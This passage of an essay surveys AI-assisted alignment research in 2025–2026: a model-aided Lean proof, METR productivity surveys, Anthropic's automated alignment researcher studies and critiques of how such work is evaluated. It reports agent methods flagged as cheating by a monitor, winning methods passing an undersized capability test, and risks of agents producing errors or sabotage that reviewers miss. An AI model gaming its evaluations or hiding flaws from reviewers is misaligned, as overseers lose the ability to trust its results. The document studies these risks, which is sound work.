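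His argument against random ideas holds up better. He describes the models as making huge numbers of attempts to see what works, with very little of the kind of thinking he does himself. He says this works for proofs because Lean rejects the attempts that fail. His imagined idea generator was useless because it lacked a check like that, and nobody has such a check for definitions.

People also did much of the important work before any model was involved. They invented natural latents, wrote down both definitions and guessed that one implied the other, which gave the models an exact statement to work on.

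The tools did help a little with choosing which statement to prove, though. The theorem limits the sum of three errors, and one contributor wanted a stronger version in which the deterministic latent would also do no worse on mediation. Another reader gave the question to Claude Opus 5, which showed that the stronger version is false. In the counterexample, X is a fair coin, Y is an unreliable copy of X, and the latent reveals X at random one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. This latent mediates very slightly better than one that is always blank. A deterministic latent can't reveal X at random, so it has to reveal more to match that mediation, which makes its redundancy error at least a hundred times as large. If the original latent reveals X one time in a million, the factor is a million, so the stronger version fails for any fixed constant.

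Claude added that the failure was "knife-edge": the counterexample no longer works if the deterministic latent is allowed to be worse at mediation by any fixed amount, however small. Claude also suggested another strengthening that would avoid the problem. In 2023 Wentworth had complained that a theorem prover could show him that a definition had failed but not how close it had come. Claude's answer did address this, though only for a small variation on a theorem that people had already stated.

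How much the theorem matters is less clear. The same contributor, who had spent a great many tokens (the units of text that users pay for) on the problem, called it a fun challenge and doubted that it was particularly important for the wider research programme. Wentworth had meanwhile moved on to interpretability experiments, so he could still work without the theorem. He and Lorell may have overrated it in 2025, as people easily do when they are stuck on a problem.

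Researchers also haven't learned much from the proof yet. The invalid proof from 2025 gave its authors more ideas. When a reader asked why such a natural-looking statement should be so hard to prove, the reply was "No idea", with the hope that a simpler proof would show why. A small constant would help, because getting close to the true value requires following the actual structure of the problem, whereas crude estimates can be enough to reach 500.

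One commenter expected that once models get much better at writing and proving formal statements, deciding what to prove next will soon hold researchers up. The commenter added that much of the useful insight is in the proofs, so reading them would become another bottleneck unless they also became easier to understand. Reading was already a bottleneck for Lorell's proof when he published it.

### Faster work and more valuable work

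METR, which tests what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They included software engineers, academics, doctoral students, founders and managers, and were not mainly alignment researchers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

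The two figures differ mostly because people choose different tasks when AI makes some of them faster. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but the dashboard isn't important to the project, and the researcher wouldn't have built it without AI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week entirely on core research. With AI, the researcher spends 30 hours on core research, which goes no faster than before, and 10 on dashboards that would have taken 90 hours by hand. These tasks would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher finishes them three times as fast. But core research gets only three quarters of its former time. If the dashboards are worth 65% as much as a full week of core research, the week is worth 0.75 + 0.65 = 1.4 times as much as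 before. If they are worth less than 25%, the researcher would have done better to spend the whole week on core research.

The difference can also go the other way, when AI lets researchers do something valuable that nobody would otherwise have tried. Lorell's proof may be an example, depending on how much the theorem turns out to matter.

METR thinks averages this high are plausible but gives several reasons to doubt them. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Two of the questions about value should have produced matching answers but didn't. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged this before. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR was able to check public work by two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

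The staff had good reason to be careful. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 software developers, who overestimated how much time AI was saving them by 40 percentage points on average. An error of that size would be, for example, thinking a task took 20% less time when it took 20% more. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is weak evidence of how much they help now, but people may be no better at judging it. Survey respondents estimated their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, around the time of the trial, and 2 times for March 2026.

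Wentworth's account of his coding is also a self-report and could be wrong in the same way. The proof is better evidence that the tools can speed up a step, because anyone can check it with Lean. Also, the two researchers who wanted it most had spent four months in 2025 without finding a valid one.

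## Can AI agents choose the direction of alignment research?

Wentworth and Lorell chose their own questions and used models to help answer them. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme published two studies in which they gave AI agents an alignment problem and a way to score solutions, then left the agents to propose ideas, run experiments and decide what to try next. Anthropic calls such an agent an automated alignment researcher, or AAR. An AAR isn't a weak tool in Wentworth's sense, because a person no longer has to do the essential thinking, so human speed no longer limits how much AI can speed up the research.

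The studies therefore test whether AI can make some of the choices. But choosing a direction can mean picking a training method for the next experiment or deciding which danger a whole field should worry about.

### One problem and nine agents

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarises the first study, which appeared in April. The study used a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A weak model takes the person's role and labels training examples, often wrongly. A stronger model learns from those labels, and researchers want it to do better than the weak model.

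The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 60% of the time scores 0, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 1.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23, or 64.6% correct in this example. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97, or 79.4%, in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The two researchers only adjusted known methods, so their score doesn't show what they could have invented with the same number of experiments.

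*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the agents succeeded in many directions the team had expected to fail. One method, which scored 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted how the strong model already grouped similar examples. The team found some of the ideas strange but could follow them all, and checking them took far less time than coming up with them would have.

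The agents developed their methods on a task that involved judging which of two chatbot answers is better. The best method also worked on mathematics, where it scored 0.94, and partly on coding, where it scored 0.47. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. It gained half a point, which could easily be noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was another of the top methods, with a score of 0.78. They suspect that they adapted it badly, though they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the models and data the agents started with.

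People chose the problem, the score, the models and the data. They also gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, said that proposing directions was the only meaningful role a human had played in this research, and that the true question is when machines will be able to do that effectively themselves.

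### Ten failures and 28 researchers

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, from August, tested this more directly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of the literature and the results so far, pick a method, write it up and train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model and posted the result for all five agents to see.

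Each failure had three to five benchmarks. Each benchmark measured what share of the gap to a perfect result a method closed, and the method's score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, its score is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, which is 0.4. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, it scores zero however well it does on the others.

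The agents improved the score on all ten failures. For each failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating, but none of the methods the study reports were among them.

The study also makes some progress beyond April's disappointing test on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The comparison probably overstates Sonnet's relative performance, because Sonnet was optimising for that audit.

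For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, though, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities too much to count. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average.

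The comparison is also unequal, as Chen and colleagues say. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try something, read the score and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it overstates how well their method works. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of about 3 points, the luckiest would appear roughly 8 points better than the average.

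On deception, ideas from six researchers closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods closed 85%. But one researcher's idea did far better than average, and Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over it at only 20%. Like the agents' winning method, that idea centered on training the model to answer under pressure as it would answer honestly without pressure. The researcher came up with it without running any experiments. Picking the best of six involves some luck, but coming up with such an idea is roughly what people mean by research taste, the ability to judge in advance which ideas are worth pursuing.

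The study also tested whether the agents would do better if a person chose their starting idea. Thirty runs began from a human idea, which the agents had to try faithfully before they could drop it, and another thirty began from the agents' own ideas. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

This differs from April, when starting directions helped a lot. The difference may be because the later agents were more capable, or because they began with a survey of the literature, which already contained a good deal of human judgment. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used a technique from one 2023 paper, and removing the survey lowered performance by almost nine percentage points, although only a single run tested this. The result suggests that agents may not need another person's idea for a problem that people have already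 studied. It provides little evidence about whether agents can choose which problems are worth studying, because people chose the ten failures and the benchmarks.

### Can many experiments replace taste?

Anthropic's researchers draw a bolder conclusion from the April study, suggesting that if agents can run experiments cheaply enough, the number of ideas might make up for a lack of taste. Wen and colleagues find it debatable whether research needs taste or just diversity, at least if taste means only choosing directions that turn out well. They expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing the evaluations that agents work towards.

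Their own development work supports part of this. When they had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the results were much worse than when the agents developed ideas as they went along. Many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. Claude was evidently a poor judge of untested ideas, but agents didn't need to be good judges when they could run a quick experiment first.

The number of attempts alone can't explain the results, however. Picking the best of 150 attempts applies only about seven bits of selection, too few to find the one-in-a-million proposal from Wentworth's objection to random ideas. The agents started from published methods, and each score showed them how close they had come, so they could keep what worked and change the rest.

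More ideas seem to help much less when there is no score to work towards. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on literature published by the end of 2025 in four areas of computing research, then compared the proposals with the papers people published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. Making a group of proposals up to 17 times larger didn't close the gap. The models found the problems people worked on more often than the concrete approaches people took.

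Experts who rated proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to those that resembled no human paper, although a proposal can be good even if nobody pursued it. The experiment didn't cover alignment, and several of the models were small and cheap, so the exact figure may not apply to the best agents.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) used stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 small experiments, and ranked them before anyone knew the results. Other agents then carried out nearly all the experiments, including those the models had ranked last. AI judges rated 194 of the 415 as sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious.

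The models were better at producing good experiments than at picking the best one. Each model wrote five experiments at a time, and its top choice matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would. But there was no evidence that its choice was better than the experiment it had written first. The judges were also language models, so they may have shared some of the models' blind spots.

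A poor ranking hardly matters if all five experiments are easy to run, but it matters a great deal if each takes months or if nobody can tell afterwards which one succeeded. Kanke also cites a METR risk assessment of four leading AI companies, which found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas.

### What if people can't check the results?

A month after the first Anthropic study, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that evaluation is where automated alignment research could go wrong. They focus on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Steering a body of research is one of their examples.

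Another hard part of alignment research is deciding what an experiment on a safe, weak model shows about a dangerous, strong one. Developers can't release a possibly dangerous AI to see whether it does harm, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests. Someone must then judge how much a good result on the substitute proves.

Combining the evidence is hard too. Suppose each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if a new AI is safe as if it isn't. If the papers are independent, together they multiply the odds that it is safe by 2^10, or 1,024. But if all ten rest on one assumption, so that they are either all right or all wrong, they count as a single paper and only double the odds. A reviewer who misses the shared assumption will be far too confident, even if every paper reported its results correctly.

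Human research has these problems as well, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find. Training agents to please reviewers favours the errors that reviewers miss, as commenters on Leike's proposal had already warned. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers won't think to look for them. For example, an agent might put "scheming" in the name of a test file, revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes, and they can produce more research than people have time to read. Their arguments may eventually become too difficult for people to follow.

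In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Physicists believed for decades in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light, before giving it up. But if people trust a mistaken safety assessment, they may release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the mistake, even if the agents didn't sabotage anything.

These are mostly arguments about future systems, and nobody has measured whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research. Chen and colleagues reply that their setting is comparatively safe because a benchmark, rather than a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. But people choose the benchmarks, and benchmarks have gaps. In the August study, any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities was supposed to fail. But for all ten failures, the winning methods made models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for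 five of them. They passed because the test was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers found and reported this problem, but a method can also do harm that nobody thought to measure.

If evaluation becomes the bottleneck, much of the remaining work is finding measurements that stand in for what people care about. People devised one such measurement, the performance gap recovered, in 2023. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to design their own metrics at some point, and warn that any flaw in those metrics would spread to all the research that relies on them.

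### Which work is left for people?

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) appeared before either Anthropic study and placed the bottleneck in much the same area. The essay divides alignment research into four kinds of work by how easily AI can take them over.

| Kind of work | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Running a standard test on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
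| Open-ended work within a field | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Improving fast, probably not about to stall |
| Formalization | Defining deception precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps twice as fast with AI, but no step change within 18 months |
| Strategic judgment | Deciding what the field should work on | Probably the last to be automated |

Both Anthropic studies are open-ended work within a field, since the agents looked for new methods for problems that people had already defined precisely. Their success fits Africa's forecast but doesn't test the last two rows. Africa also reports the view that brute force can partly replace intuition in machine learning, but that theory will take longer because it is hard to check whether an abstraction leaves out something important.

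Africa's evidence on formalization is that three of five research agendas hadn't yet found the right precise questions. Africa admits that the quantitative evidence is thin, and that taste might be something a machine can search for. Wentworth complained in August that Claude's suggestions for next steps were still mostly useless, which is consistent with the forecast, but he is one researcher. If Africa is right, making experiments easier to run makes good judgment more valuable, because a researcher who chooses well can get far more done. Africa therefore advises funders to stop paying for people who mainly carry out experiments and to invest in people with good taste.

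Joe Carlsmith had suggested a way past this bottleneck a year earlier. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* counts finding a formalization as conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. This holds even when the result is pure mathematics, because no proof can show that a definition captures the intended idea.

Carlsmith wants automated researchers to run many experiments on how people could supervise such work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reach those results with the AI's help, using different methods of supervision. Specialists already know the answers, so they can see which methods work. Another test would check whether a person who doesn't know the subject picks the true answer when one AI argues for it and another argues for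 a false one.

Carlsmith concedes that such tests are harder to run in subjects like philosophy, where nobody has a set of known answers to check against, but thinks philosophers often agree on what counts as a good argument even when they disagree about the conclusion. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an AI able to do conceptual research won't itself require major conceptual advances, just as building an AI physicist might not require much new physics.

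Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests, including ones in which experts grade work that non-experts have supervised. They are less confident that the results would carry over to real alignment research. A method that works in string theory might fail on a question about a future AI's motives, and nobody could measure the failure directly. They also argue that existing methods such as debate work best when a claim breaks into a chain of deductions. A safety assessment instead combines many uncertain findings that may share the same flaw.

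Weak-to-strong supervision, the subject of the April study, is a small part of Carlsmith's plan. Anthropic chose it partly because a method that worked across many fields could help train agents to judge work with less clear-cut answers, such as scoping a research project. But the agents' best method fell well short on coding, where people can at least check the answers.
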